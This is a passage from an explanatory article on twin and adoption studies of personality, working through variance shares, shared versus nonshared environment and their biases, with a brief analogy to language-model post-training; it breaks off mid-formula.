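# Does parenting leave a lasting mark on personality? The behavioral-genetic evidence and what it implies about training language models

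## The claim, and how differences between people are divided into causes

Behavioral genetics is the study of why people differ in behavior, ability and temperament, and how far those differences are associated with their genes or their surroundings. Researchers mostly compare twins, ordinary siblings, and children who grew up in adoptive families. Among adults from the ordinary range of families that take part in such research, two people who grew up in the same home are about as alike in personality as expected from their genes, and the home itself adds little or nothing to the likeness. For most of the twentieth century, behavioral scientists had assumed that traits run in families for environmental reasons, as Plomin and Kawakami describe in *Nature, nurture and nonshared environment in cognitive development*.

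The psychologist Eric Turkheimer included a weaker version of this among his laws of behavior genetics, that growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes do. An effect smaller than that of genes could still be large. Neither version implies that parents have no influence. Maccoby (2000), in *Parenting and Its Effects on Children*, wrote that there is clear evidence that parents can and do influence their children, and also accepted that twin and adoption studies are a sound way to estimate genetic effects. These views are compatible because the finding concerns differences between people, which is a narrower matter than influence.

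The finding also comes up in arguments about language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The result is a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. Post-training includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Some people liken post-training to upbringing and infer that it shapes a model less deeply than pretraining does, much as parents seem to leave little mark on adult personality. Whether this inference holds depends a good deal on what "little mark" means in the human case.

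### Personality as a set of scores

Researchers mostly compare personalities using scores on the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, a genetic study of these traits, describes them as the dominant model in the field. Openness covers curiosity and a taste for new ideas, conscientiousness covers order and self-discipline, and agreeableness covers warmth and cooperation. Extraverts are sociable and energetic. People high in neuroticism worry easily and have more low moods.

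Researchers measure personality with a questionnaire. People rate how well each of a series of short statements, such as one about being talkative, describes them on a five-point scale. The researcher reverses the scores for statements worded in the opposite direction, such as one about being quiet, and then averages the answers for each trait. The Big Five Inventory, a common short form, has 44 statements, and the longer NEO inventory has 240. Some studies also ask a spouse or friend to rate the person.

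An average of 3.6 on extraversion means nothing unless one knows how other people answered. Researchers therefore convert each score into its distance from the group average, measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the scores are spread. If scores follow the usual bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people. The converted scores no longer show what the group average was.

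### Variance and heritability

Neale Lab's *Heritability 201*, a genetics primer, defines variance as the average squared difference between a randomly chosen person and the average person. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Among the men and women in UK Biobank, a large British health database, height in inches has a variance of 13.3 and a standard deviation of 3.7.

When several independent influences add up to an outcome, their variances add up too, and the whole method depends on this. Suppose that genetic differences alone would give scores on some test a standard deviation of 3 points, and environmental differences alone would give them a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 9 and 16, which sum to 25, so the scores have a standard deviation of 5, not the 7 you would get by adding the standard deviations. Genes account for 9/25 of the variance, or 36%, and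 environments for the other 64%. Each of these fractions is a variance share, the fraction of the differences between individuals in a population that a given cause accounts for.

Heritability is the share of variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences, in one population at one time. Byrnes illustrates this in *Heritability* with a thought experiment. If everyone in the world had the same DNA, eye color would vary much less, height somewhat less, and native language just as much, so their worldwide heritabilities are high, medium and zero, respectively. Genes build arms, but the number of arms a person has is low in heritability because nearly everyone has two, and he assumes that most exceptions come from accidents.

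A trait can also be highly heritable without genes affecting it through a direct biological mechanism. In an example that Byrnes quotes and Turkheimer credits to the sociologist Christopher Jencks, a society despises children with red hair, mothers underfeed them, schools discriminate against them, and they grow up with low IQ scores. The genes for red hair would then correlate with IQ. The resulting variance would count as genetic even though cruelty caused it, because the differences in treatment follow differences in DNA. Similarly, if strong-willed children provoke stricter parenting and the strictness affects them later, heritability includes that effect to the extent that genes made them strong-willed.

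Heritability also changes with the population. Byrnes believes that height is less heritable in countries where many people are malnourished, because food also causes differences in height there. Maccoby notes that estimates for a given trait vary widely from sample to sample. More generally, Plomin and Kawakami say that the research describes "what is", meaning the sources of difference in a particular population at a particular time, and does not predict "what could be" under other conditions.

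### What "shared" means

Researchers split the variance not attributed to genes into two parts. Shared environment covers non-genetic influences that make people from the same family more alike, and nonshared environment covers those that make them differ, along with measurement error.

Despite their names, shared and nonshared environment are defined by whether influences make siblings more or less alike, not by whether both siblings experienced them. Suppose two sisters watch their parents divorce, and as a result one becomes more anxious and the other more self-reliant. Both experienced the divorce, but its effect counts as nonshared because it made them less alike. Conversely, if two brothers had different teachers who happened to make both of them more orderly, that effect would add to the shared part. Turkheimer and Waldron (2000), in *Nonshared Environment*, distinguish the effective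 environment, defined by its effects on siblings, from the objective environment, defined by whether siblings experienced the same events. As shares of variance, shared and nonshared environment refer only to the effective one.

A family can therefore have real effects that twin studies do not count as shared environment. *Nurture net of nature* (2015) compared identical twins with each other and found that many features of their shared surroundings altered how strongly their separate experiences affected their school achievement and verbal intelligence in adolescence. A standard twin analysis would count these effects as nonshared, even though they depend on the shared surroundings. The study measured academic outcomes, so it does not show how much of this misclassification happens for personality.

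Some family effects are also counted as genetic. Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in which a genetic tendency to conform makes college more likely in some households and less likely in others. The simplest twin analysis would attribute that variation to genes alone, even though the household determines whether the tendency raises or lowers the chance of college. Byrnes also relays an argument, based partly on adoption data about schooling, that such interactions are unimportant in practice. He finds it reasonable but says he is not an expert.

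Nonshared environment includes many different things. Byrnes lists the luck of meeting a friend who leads to a job or a spouse, random variation in biological development, and the few hundred new mutations that separate an average pair of identical twins. It also includes measurement error. If people's questionnaire scores correlate at only .80 with their own scores a few weeks later, then twins with exactly the same underlying trait would also correlate at about .80, and the missing 20% would count as nonshared environment even if nothing in their lives had differed. When John Loehlin and Robert Nichols first reported the pattern for personality in 1976, they wrote that environment seemed to account for at least half the variance, but that it was an environment for which twins are "correlated close to zero" (quoted in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*).

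### From twin correlations to variance shares

Researchers can estimate the three shares from two correlations, one between the scores of identical twins and one between the scores of fraternal twins. Identical twins have virtually the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds of twin normally grow up together. A correlation of 0 means that one twin's score doesn't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other's exactly. If the scores are standardized and the correlation is .40, then when one twin is one standard deviation above average, the best guess for the other is .40 standard deviations above average.

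Now treat each person's score as the sum of a genetic part, a shared environmental part and a nonshared part, and suppose that the three are independent. Call their variance shares A, C and E, the letters that the field uses (A for additive genetic effects, C for the common environment). Since they are shares, A + C + E = 1. The correlation between two people equals the share of variance that comes from what they have in common. Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common. Fraternal twins have half of A and all of C. Writing rMZ for the correlation of identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ for that of fraternal (dizygotic) twins:

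rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first removes C and leaves half of A. Doubling the difference gives heritability:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

The shared environment is what remains of the identical twins' likeness after heritability comes out of it:

C = rMZ − A = 2rDZ − rMZ

Whatever keeps identical twins from being perfectly alike is the nonshared part:

E = 1 − rMZ

Researchers still use these formulas unchanged, for example in *Why children differ in motivation to learn*, a study of more than 13,000 twins in six countries.

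Suppose that identical twins correlate at .46 on some trait and fraternal twins at .23. Heritability is then 2 × (.46 − .23), or 46%. Shared environment is 2 × .23 − .46, or zero, and nonshared environment is 1 − .46, or 54%. Shared environment is zero because fraternal twins, who are half as alike genetically as identical twins, are also exactly half as alike on the trait. Adult personality roughly fits this pattern.

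Another trait might have correlations of .75 for identical twins and .50 for fraternal twins. Its heritability is 2 × (.75 − .50), or 50%, about the same as before. But the fraternal correlation is well over half the identical one, and the excess counts as shared environment, which comes to 2 × .50 − .75, or 25%. The remaining 25% is nonshared environment.

| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment | Nonshared environment |
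|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trait | .46 | .23 | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| Second trait | .75 | .50 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The estimate of shared environment is the least reliable of the three because its formula doubles the fraternal correlation. If an unlucky sample had put the first trait's fraternal correlation at .28, the estimate would have risen from zero to 10%. The calculation also depends on the assumptions that genetic effects add up, that parents do not resemble each other genetically, and that identical twins do not have more similar environments merely because they are identical. If one of these assumptions is false, the result can be impossible. Correlations of .46 and .18, for example, give a shared environment of minus 10%. A negative estimate usually means that genes act in combination rather than one by one.

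Adoption studies estimate the effect of shared environment more directly. Adoptive siblings are genetically unrelated but grow up in the same family, so they share all of C and none of A, and their correlation estimates shared environment without any subtraction or doubling. Identical twins who grew up apart share all of A and none of C, so their correlation estimates heritability. Adoption studies can detect a lasting effect of the home when there is one. Plomin and Kawakami cite a correlation of .37 between adoptive siblings in years of schooling, which they trace largely to decisions about university made in the teens. Adoption studies can also detect effects that fade. In one study they cite, adoptive siblings' general cognitive ability correlated at .33 when they were about 8 years old and at .02 ten years later.

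### From a variance share to the size of an effect

Even if shared environment explains only 5% of the variance in a trait, a family one standard deviation more favorable for that trait raises a child's score by about .22 standard deviations. The effect is the square root of the variance share because variance is in squared units. A child's score can be written as c × F plus everything else, where F is how favorable the family is for the trait, in standard deviations. The variance that families contribute is then c², and if c² is .05, c is about .22. Del Giudice (2021) makes the same point with a correlation of .30, which explains only 9% of the variance but still means that a change of one standard deviation in one quantity predicts a change of .30 standard deviations in the other.

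| Shared environment | Shift from a family one standard deviation better | An average child would move to about |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | .10 standard deviations | the 54th percentile |
| 5% | .22 | the 59th |
| 10% | .32 | the 62nd |
| 25% | .50 | the 69th |

On the scale of height in UK Biobank, .22 standard deviations would be about four fifths of an inch. A family at the 90th percentile and one at the 10th are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, so at a 5% share their children would differ on average by more than half a standard deviation. Knowing the family would still help little in predicting any one child, because it would shrink the spread of likely outcomes by less than 3%. F also includes everything siblings share that affects the trait, including the neighborhood and the school. A single parenting habit is only part of that and would normally shift the trait by less.

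The square root also makes a result of "about zero" less conclusive than it looks. A study that cannot distinguish a share of 0% from one of 2% cannot rule out a shift of .14 standard deviations.

The economist Bryan Caplan converts the share into an everyday quantity differently and gets a smaller number. Writing on Econlib, he takes a shared environment of 10% and imagines someone who grew up with an unrelated baby. If that person is one standard deviation above average, he says, the other should be only .1 above. This is the right way to predict how alike two adoptive siblings will be. To estimate the effect of a better family, we should instead use the square root of the share, .32. Caplan's number is smaller because a sibling's score is only weak evidence of how favorable the family was. The factor of .32 therefore applies twice, once in estimating the family from the sibling and once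 in estimating the other child from the family, and .32 × .32 is .1.

### Influences that every family supplies

Both conversions describe the effects of differences between families. Nearly every family teaches its children to speak, and a child who never learned would lead a radically different life, so the family has an enormous effect here. But because nearly all families do it, this effect accounts for almost none of the variance between people.

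Native language is an even clearer example. It varies a great deal across the world, and home and community account for practically all of the variance. In a town where everyone speaks Portuguese, there is no variance to divide, yet home and community influence each child's language just as strongly.

Adding the same amount to everyone's score raises the average but leaves the differences between people unchanged, so the twin correlations and the shares of variance calculated from them stay the same. If a change in parenting across a country made everyone in the next generation half a standard deviation more conscientious, a twin study of that generation would give the same heritability and shared environment as before. The rise would not show up in the standardized scores either.

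A parenting practice can have a large effect on children yet explain little of the variation between them if it is very common or very rare. Suppose a practice raises a trait by one standard deviation in every child who gets it, and a fraction p of families follow it. It then contributes p × (1 − p) of the trait's variance. That is 25% when half of families follow it, but only about 1% when 99 in 100 do or when one in 100 does.

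Plomin and Kawakami therefore limit their conclusions to the normal range of families who take part in research, which leaves out extremes of neglect and abuse. Byrnes applies the same limit to unusually favorable families. He suggests that a child adopted and raised by David Burns, a well-known cognitive behavioral therapist, might learn unusual skill in handling emotions and suffer much less depression as an adult. He presents this as a guess. Twin and adoption studies cannot test it, because hardly any of the families in them have a parent with that skill.

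## Twins raised together

Loehlin and Nichols based their 1976 conclusions on 850 pairs of twins who answered long questionnaires about personality and interests. They also found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins by about the same margin on trait after trait, which they called a "curious uniformity of identical-fraternal differences" (quoted in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*). Hundreds of studies have since made the same comparison, and their pooled results are precise enough to estimate how large a family effect they could have missed.

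### The pooled correlations

Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (2015), pooled nearly every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, a total of 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits ranging from the structure of the eyeball to religion. The reported total of 14.6 million twin pairs counts the same twins again for each trait a study measured. Without that repetition, the total is about 2.2 million.

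In temperament and personality, the most studied category, identical twins correlated at .47 and fraternal twins at .23. From these correlations, the formulas give 48% for heritability, −1% for shared environment and 53% for nonshared environment. *The genetics of neuroticism* also reports a heritability of 48%, from a twin study of neuroticism alone with 29,496 pairs from six groups.

Based on the standard errors that Polderman and colleagues give for the two correlations, the estimate of the shared environment's share has a margin of roughly 4 percentage points either way. If the assumptions behind the formulas hold, the data rule out a share of 10% but not one of 3%, which would still mean a shift of .17 standard deviations. The true margin is somewhat wider, because the calculation treats the studies as independent, although many draw on the same twin registries.

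Polderman and colleagues also estimated how many individual results were consistent with a correlation between fraternal twins exactly half that between identical twins. For personality, the estimate was 84% of 568 results, compared with 69% for all traits together. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a study can fit the pattern merely by being too small to detect a departure from it.

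The same method does find shared environment for other traits. In the table, the last column applies the formula to the pooled correlations.

| Trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament and personality | .47 | .23 | −1% |
| Personality disorders | .45 | .23 | 1% |
| Conduct disorder | .66 | .41 | 16% |
| Higher-level cognition | .71 | .44 | 17% |
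| Tobacco-related disorders | .72 | .47 | 22% |
| Social values | .49 | .41 | 33% |

The near-zero figure for personality is therefore not something that twin studies produce whatever the trait.

Across all 17,804 traits, published estimates of shared environment averaged 17%, while the formula gives 4%. The difference comes from how researchers choose their models. Two correlations are not enough to estimate both shared environment and non-additive genetic effects (effects of genes in combination), so researchers include one and leave out the other. They include shared environment if the fraternal correlation is more than half the identical one. Otherwise they include non-additive effects, which in effect sets shared environment to zero. Even if the true share were zero for every trait, chance would push about half of the studies above zero. Those studies would publish a positive number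 and the rest would publish zero, so the average would be positive. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review, reports the same discrepancy for cognitive traits, with 10% by the formula and 18% from the published models.

A third of the studies used American twins. About 0.2% used twins from Africa, 0.5% from South America and 5% from Asia, so the figures mostly describe differences among people in rich Western countries.

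### From infancy to old age

Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, combined 24 studies that had measured the same people more than once. The studies covered 21,057 pairs between the ages of 1 and 86, nearly all of them twins raised together. Briley and Tucker-Drob left shared environment out of their models because earlier work had rarely found that it affected personality, and most of the original studies had dropped it too. Their results therefore don't show whether the home matters more in childhood. If the home does make young siblings more alike, that likeness would appear in these models mostly as genetic influence.

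Briley and Tucker-Drob could follow the balance between genes and nonshared environment. Heritability was nearly 70% close to birth and fell with age. They also looked at stability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, adjusted to a gap of about five and a half years. Stability has an environmental part and a genetic part, which depends on how heritable the trait is at each age and how strongly the genetic influences at the two ages are correlated. For example, if heritability is .50 on both occasions and the genetic influences correlate at .80, genes contribute .50 × .80, or .40, to stability. If the scores correlate at .60, the environment contributes the other .20.

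The next table uses their smooth curves, and the heritability and total stability at 60 are calculated from the published equations.

| Age | Heritability | Stability | Genetic part | Environmental part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 59% | .55 | .38 | .17 |
| 30 | 47% | .64 | .38 | .25 |
| 60 | 38% | .69 | .38 | .31 |

Personality becomes more stable with age, and nearly all of the increase in stability comes from the environment. The 53% nonshared share seems to be more than noise in questionnaires. When Briley and Tucker-Drob corrected for measurement error, the environmental share fell from 52% to 31%, but what remained grew more durable with age. Over five and a half years, the corrected environmental influences correlated at .52 from age 15, .69 from age 30 and .88 from age 60. Their correction can overshoot, so they treat 31% as a lower bound and the stability figures as upper bounds.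 Even so, experience seems to leave lasting marks on adult personality, though mostly ones that differ between siblings.

The fall in heritability is less certain than the rise in stability. Parents rate small children, whereas adults rate themselves, so the rater changes along with age. Parents may exaggerate the differences between children who are not identical twins, which would inflate heritability estimates. In one study of two-year-olds, the heritability of activity level was .84 when parents rated the children and .55 when observers did. When Briley and Tucker-Drob used only self-reports, which start at age 9, they found that stability still rose but heritability did not decline significantly. Kandler, Bratko and colleagues (2021), in *How genetic and environmental variance in personality traits shift across the life span*, likewise describe the findings on falling heritability as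 inconsistent and its causes as unclear.

### What can hide or inflate a shared environment

Non-additive genetic effects are the most important reason for caution about the zero. The effect of a gene variant may depend on the other copy of the same gene, which geneticists call dominance, or on variants elsewhere in the genome. Identical twins share all such combinations. Fraternal twins share a quarter of the variance due to dominance, and less than that for most interactions between genes. If D is the variance share of dominance, the correlations become:

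rMZ = A + D + C

rDZ = ½A + ¼D + C

The usual formula for shared environment, 2rDZ − rMZ, then gives C − ½D. The estimate is therefore too low by half the variance due to dominance, and interactions between genes can lower it by more.

Suppose that additive genes account for 30% of the variance, dominance for 12% and shared environment for 6%. Identical twins would correlate at .48 and fraternal twins at .24, which is within .01 of the pooled figures for personality. The formulas would give a heritability of 48% and no shared environment, yet a family one standard deviation more favorable would shift a child by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The pooled correlations show that shared environment roughly equals half of dominance. The simplest explanation is that both are near zero, but they need not be. Polderman and colleagues say that a good fit does not prove the simple model.

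Keller, Coventry and colleagues (2005) added 3,241 ordinary siblings to a sample of 9,672 twins because twins alone reveal little about non-additive effects. They reported widespread evidence for such effects across eight personality scales. They also argued that influences specific to twins can mask these effects. Twins are the same age, shared a womb and often sit in the same classroom, which can make them more alike than siblings born years apart. These influences raise the correlations for identical and fraternal twins equally, which raises the estimate of shared environment, while non-additive effects lower it.

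Other biases also make the estimate of shared environment too high. People tend to marry people like themselves, and when this holds for a heritable trait, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic variation. If they shared 52% of it, and additive genes accounted for 45% of the variance, the estimate would be about 2 points too high. Parents also supply both genes and surroundings. Sociable parents may pass on genes for sociability and also keep a house full of guests. If the guests make the children more sociable, siblings become more alike whatever their genetic relatedness, and, as Briley and Tucker-Drob explain, this effect is counted as shared environment.

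Random measurement error lowers both twin correlations by the same proportion, so it shrinks the estimate of shared environment but can't reduce it to zero. The questionnaires that Briley and Tucker-Drob reviewed had an average reliability of .78. At that reliability, if shared environment explained 5% of the variance, the estimate would be about 4%.

Rating bias can do more damage. Parents who exaggerate the differences between fraternal twins lower the fraternal correlation, and a drop of .05 lowers the estimate of shared environment by 10 percentage points. Adults rating themselves can make a similar mistake. Someone with a very outgoing twin may feel shy by comparison and report being shy, even if both are more outgoing than most people. Briley and Tucker-Drob found only trivial differences between results from self-reports and from other people's ratings, but this doesn't rule out bias,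 since each kind of rating can be distorted in its own way.

### Why other relatives give a lower heritability

Vukasović and Bratko (2015), in *Heritability of personality*, started from 134 studies and kept 62 independent results, covering more than 100,000 people who rated their own personalities. The average heritability was .40, but twin studies gave .47 and family and adoption studies gave .22. Results were similar for men and women and across personality questionnaires, and correcting for possible publication bias did not change the conclusion.

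According to *The genetics of neuroticism*, Vukasović and Bratko attributed the difference to non-additive genetic effects. Parents pass on single copies of genes, not the pairs that produce dominance, so parents and children resemble each other only through additive effects. Doubling a parent–child correlation therefore gives only additive (narrow-sense) heritability, and a figure of .22 corresponds to a correlation of .11. Twin studies pick up both additive and non-additive effects, and their formula overstates the non-additive ones.

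But non-additive effects can't be the whole explanation. Full siblings are genetically as alike as fraternal twins, so dominance should raise both correlations equally. Yet *Familial Similarity and Heritability of Personality Traits and Life Satisfaction Are Higher*, by Mõttus, Kandler and colleagues, reports a correlation of .23 for fraternal twins and usually .15 or less for ordinary siblings. The influences specific to twins that Keller and colleagues discuss would explain this gap, and so would the fact that siblings who answer in the same year are at different stages of life.

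All of these figures would follow if additive genes accounted for 21% of the variance, genetic dominance for 18%, influences specific to twins for 8%, and the family environment that ordinary siblings share for none.

| Pair | How the shares add up | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | .21 + .18 + .08 | .47 |
| Fraternal twins | .105 + .045 + .08 | .23 |
| Ordinary siblings | .105 + .045 | .15 |
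| Parent and child | .105 | .11 |

This example is an illustration, not an estimate, because other combinations come close. It shows that the gap between .47 and .22 can arise even if the home has no effect, and that 48% can overstate the genetic share, which is 39% here.

Measurement could explain another part of the gap. Mõttus and colleagues argue that relying on a single method, such as self-report, distorts the correlations between relatives, and that correcting this requires combining several methods. They had 2,518 people rate themselves and had someone else rate each of them independently. Parent-child and sibling correlations were then about .20, at least a third higher than usual. Narrow-sense heritability was around 40%, compared with a typical 25% from self-reports. These figures come from the abstract of the 2024 preprint, which the blog Assistant Village Idiot (2024) reproduces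 in *Not Sure What To Make of This*. The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. According to PsyPost's *Life satisfaction and personality share strong genetic roots, new findings reveal*, the researchers acknowledge that the participants were mostly Estonian and the informants were not randomly selected.

Better measurement should also raise twin correlations, so the 40% is not directly comparable with the old .47 from twins. According to Mõttus, quoted in Medical Xpress (2024), the most accurate estimates suggest that about two thirds of the reasons people differ in personality have something to do with their genes. If that figure includes non-additive effects, it still exceeds the 40% by about a quarter of the variance, and better measurement has raised both numbers without closing the gap. Mõttus adds that even two thirds is not enough to make parents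 and children much more similar than strangers. At a correlation of .20, knowing the parent's score narrows the range of likely outcomes for the child by only about 2%.

### The equal environments assumption

Another possible explanation for the gap would leave more room for the family's influence. Twin studies rely on the equal environments assumption, which holds that identical twins are not treated more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait being studied. Parents and others plainly do treat identical twins more alike in some respects, for example by dressing them alike and mixing them up. In Loehlin and Nichols's study, identical twins also gave more similar accounts than fraternal twins of how often their parents had kissed them. The dispute is over whether any of this affects personality.

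If it does, identical twins have an extra source of similarity. If that source accounts for a share V of the variance, then rMZ = A + C + V, while the fraternal correlation is still ½A + C. The formulas then overstate heritability by 2V and understate shared environment by V. Leaving non-additive effects aside, the pooled correlations for personality imply the following for different values of V.

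| Extra likeness from similar treatment | True heritability | True shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | −1% |
| 5% | 38% | 4% |
| 10% | 28% | 9% |
| 13% | 22% | 12% |
| 24% | 0% | 23% |

The fourth row matches the .22 from family and adoption studies, so unequal treatment could explain the gap just as well as non-additive effects. In that case the family would matter a good deal, since a share of 12% corresponds to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation.

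One way researchers have tested the assumption is to compare some pairs of identical twins with others. If similar treatment creates similar personalities, twins whose parents dressed them alike and kept them in the same classes should be more alike in personality than twins whose parents did not. Loehlin and Nichols made this comparison and found hardly any difference. But the test covers only the kinds of treatment researchers asked about, and it cannot detect the effects of anything all identical twins share, such as looking the same to strangers.

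Another test uses twins whose parents believed they were identical when they were fraternal, or the reverse, until a blood or DNA test corrected them. How alike the twins are should match what their families believed if treatment drives the likeness, and the test result if genes do. Results have mostly favored genes, but such families are few, and twins whom parents misjudge may be unusual in how alike they look or act.

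Defenders of twin studies add that parents often treat identical twins alike because the twins have similar temperaments. Identical twins are more likely to be equally cheerful as babies and so to get equally many smiles, and heritability by definition includes the effects of those smiles. Critics reply that this makes heritability a poor guide to the effects of upbringing. Both are right, since they disagree partly about what the word "genetic" should cover. The defense works when parents respond to how the children behave, but not when people treat identical twins alike simply because they are identical.

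The more cautious critics conclude that twin studies overstate heritability by an unknown amount, and the harshest conclude that the method cannot separate genes from environment at all. Defenders conclude that the bias is small. Twin studies could even understate heritability if identical twins try to be different from each other. According to the review *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences*, violations of the twin method's assumptions can push heritability estimates in either direction and may matter more for some traits than others.

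In the data pooled by Polderman and colleagues, the identical-twin correlation exceeds the fraternal one by .07 for social interactions, .24 for personality and .37 for height. These differences don't support the idea, which the uniformity noticed by Loehlin and Nichols might suggest, that being an identical twin generally adds a similar amount of likeness to every trait. Critics can still say that treatment affects some traits more than others.

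Their case is harder to defend toward the bottom of the table. For the heritability of personality to be zero, similar treatment would have to account for 24% of the variance and shared environment for another 23%. Unrelated children raised in the same family would then correlate at about .23 in personality, or a little less because they differ in age.

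## Adoptive siblings and twins raised apart

The Texas Adoption Project studied families who had adopted through a single agency. Unrelated children who grew up together in these families correlated at about .04 in personality, far below the .23 we would expect if genes had no effect.

Non-additive genetic effects can't hide a shared environment in the correlation between adoptive siblings, and neither can the special treatment of identical twins. Identical twins who grew up apart give a second estimate when we compare them with identical twins who grew up together. In the same notation as before, with D now covering all non-additive genetic effects and V the extra likeness from similar treatment:

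rMZ (together) = A + D + C + V

rMZ (apart) = A + D

The difference is C + V, since the non-additive effects drop out. If it is small, both C and V must be small.

Studies of adoptees and of twins raised apart have biases too, but different ones from ordinary twin studies. Agencies select adoptive parents and sometimes match children to homes, and twins raised apart sometimes meet.

### Adoptive families in Texas

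Loehlin, Horn and Willerman (1981), in *Personality Resemblance in Adoptive Families*, studied 300 families who had adopted through a church-related home for unwed mothers. The families had 469 adopted children, who had joined them within days of birth, and 167 biological children. Parents and children aged 8 and over answered questionnaires by the psychologist Raymond Cattell, and one parent, usually the mother, also rated all the children. Only about 2% of the adopted children were 15 or older, so the results are for children still living at home.

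The adoptive sibling correlation of .04 is a median over ten scales and about 120 pairs, with a margin of roughly .06 either way. The scales were also very noisy. In children, two versions of the same scale correlated at only .4 to .5, whereas the typical questionnaire in Briley and Tucker-Drob's review had a reliability of .78. A shared environment that explained 23% of the variance on a typical questionnaire would therefore produce a correlation of about .23 × .45/.78, or .13, on these scales, and one that explained 12% would produce about .07. The Texas result is hard to reconcile with 23% but not with 12%.

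The median correlation was .17 for siblings of the same sex and about zero for a brother and sister. This could mean that families influence boys and girls differently, but there were only about 35 same-sex pairs because most couples wanted one child of each sex. Twins are the same age and usually the same sex, so Loehlin and colleagues also found it a little surprising that twin studies show so little effect of shared environment if age and sex matter this much.

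Adoptive parents and their children correlated at .06. Unlike the sibling correlation, this one is already an effect size and needs no square root, because a parent's score is one measured feature of the home. A child whose adoptive parent scores one standard deviation higher on a trait would score .06 standard deviations higher on average. But the correlation leaves out everything about the home that the parent's score on that trait doesn't capture, which can be a lot. Plomin and Kawakami report that adoptive parents' years of schooling correlate at only .08 with their children's, on average across eight studies, although adoptive siblings correlate at .37 on the same outcome.

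Biological parents and children in the Texas families also correlated at only .06, even though they shared both genes and a home. Either genes and home had little effect on these children, or the measurements were too poor to show it. To find out, Loehlin and colleagues kept only the children whose questionnaire answers agreed with their parent's ratings, about 55% of those who had both. The median parent–child correlation rose to .19 for biological children and .14 for adopted ones. The evidence for genes came mostly from extraversion, where most of the biological correlations were between .36 and .47. For emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, the biological and adoptive correlations were closer, and Loehlin and colleagues thought the likeness mostly reflected the home. They warned that the samples were too small for confidence. Half of each child's score in this analysis also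 came from a parent's rating, and parents who see their children as like themselves would raise the correlation.

Loehlin and colleagues cite for comparison two Minnesota adoption studies, which found correlations of .01 and .07 between adoptive siblings and .05 and .04 between adoptive parents and children. With the Texas study included, the three sibling correlations average .04. Taken at face value, this means that the family environment siblings share accounts for 4% of the variation in personality, so a family one standard deviation more favorable shifts a child by .20 standard deviations. Correcting for measurement error in the questionnaires would raise both figures.

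Adoption studies have also found less genetic influence than twin studies would suggest. In a 1998 report from the Colorado Adoption Project, Robert Plomin and his colleagues compared the personality scores of birth parents with those of 240 of their children, whom other families had adopted, when the children were 16. The average correlation was .01. Joseph, a critic of this research, takes this in *The Lost Study* (2013) as a sign that genes have no influence on personality. Plomin's team estimated an average heritability of 14% and concluded that non-additive genetic effects must account for the rest of the heritability found in twin studies. In Texas, Loehlin et al. found a low but statistically significant resemblance in extraversion between unwed mothers and the children they had given up for adoption. Even if Joseph is right about genes, his argument does not imply a larger effect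 of the home, because the resemblance between adoptive siblings measures that effect without any genetic estimate. The variance would instead be attributed to the nonshared environment.

### Twins who grew up in different homes

Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues (1988), in *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together*, gave four groups of twins the same questionnaire, which has 11 fairly independent scales and three broader ones that combine them. The table shows the median correlation over the 11 scales.

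| | Raised together | Raised apart | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | .52 (217 pairs) | .49 (44 pairs) | .03 |
| Fraternal twins | .23 (114 pairs) | .21 (27 pairs) | .02 |

By the equations above, shared environment and the special treatment of identical twins together account for about 3% of the variance. Because the estimate rests on only 44 identical pairs raised apart, the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points either way. The true figure could plausibly be 10%, but it is unlikely to be 25%, which is what the two effects would have to total for unequal treatment to explain the gap between twin and family studies.

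Tellegen and colleagues also fitted a model to all four groups at once, with separate terms for additive and non-additive genetic effects. On average, genes accounted for 48% of the variance. Tellegen and colleagues describe the family's contribution as negligible on 12 of the 14 scales, but that mostly means the estimates were not statistically significant. The family's share averages 7% over the 11 narrower scales, which would correspond to a shift of about .27 standard deviations. This average is probably somewhat too high, because the model does not allow negative shares and the estimates for four of the scales are exactly zero.

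The family did have an effect on one of the 11 scales, Social Closeness, which measures how much people value warm relationships. Identical twins' scores on it correlated at .57 if they had grown up together and .29 if they had grown up apart, and the family accounted for an estimated 19% of the variation. The family also accounted for an estimated 22% of the variation in Positive Emotionality, a broad scale close to extraversion. These results overlap because Social Closeness is part of Positive Emotionality. The result for Social Closeness alone is weak enough that testing 14 scales might have produced it by chance, but the one for Positive Emotionality is stronger.

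Tellegen and colleagues offered an explanation that they called partly speculative. People tend to respond to warmth with warmth, so a family can settle into one level of closeness that affects all its members. Dominance should instead make siblings different, because people tend to respond to it with submission. Consistent with this, the scale for Social Potency, which covers leadership and influence over others, showed no significant family effect.

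One objection to studies of this kind is that adoption agencies may place children in homes like those of their birth parents, or place separated twins in homes like each other's. Horn (1983) explained the problem for parents and children. If agencies assigned children at random, likeness between adoptive parent and child could only come from the home. Selective placement makes adoptive and birth parents resemble each other, so some of the likeness becomes genetic. This inflates estimates of shared environment, and the adoptive correlations for personality are small anyway. For twins raised apart, placement works in the other direction. If their homes correlate at k on whatever matters for the trait, the twins share a fraction k of C, and leaving V aside:

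rMZ (together) − rMZ (apart) = (1 − k) × C

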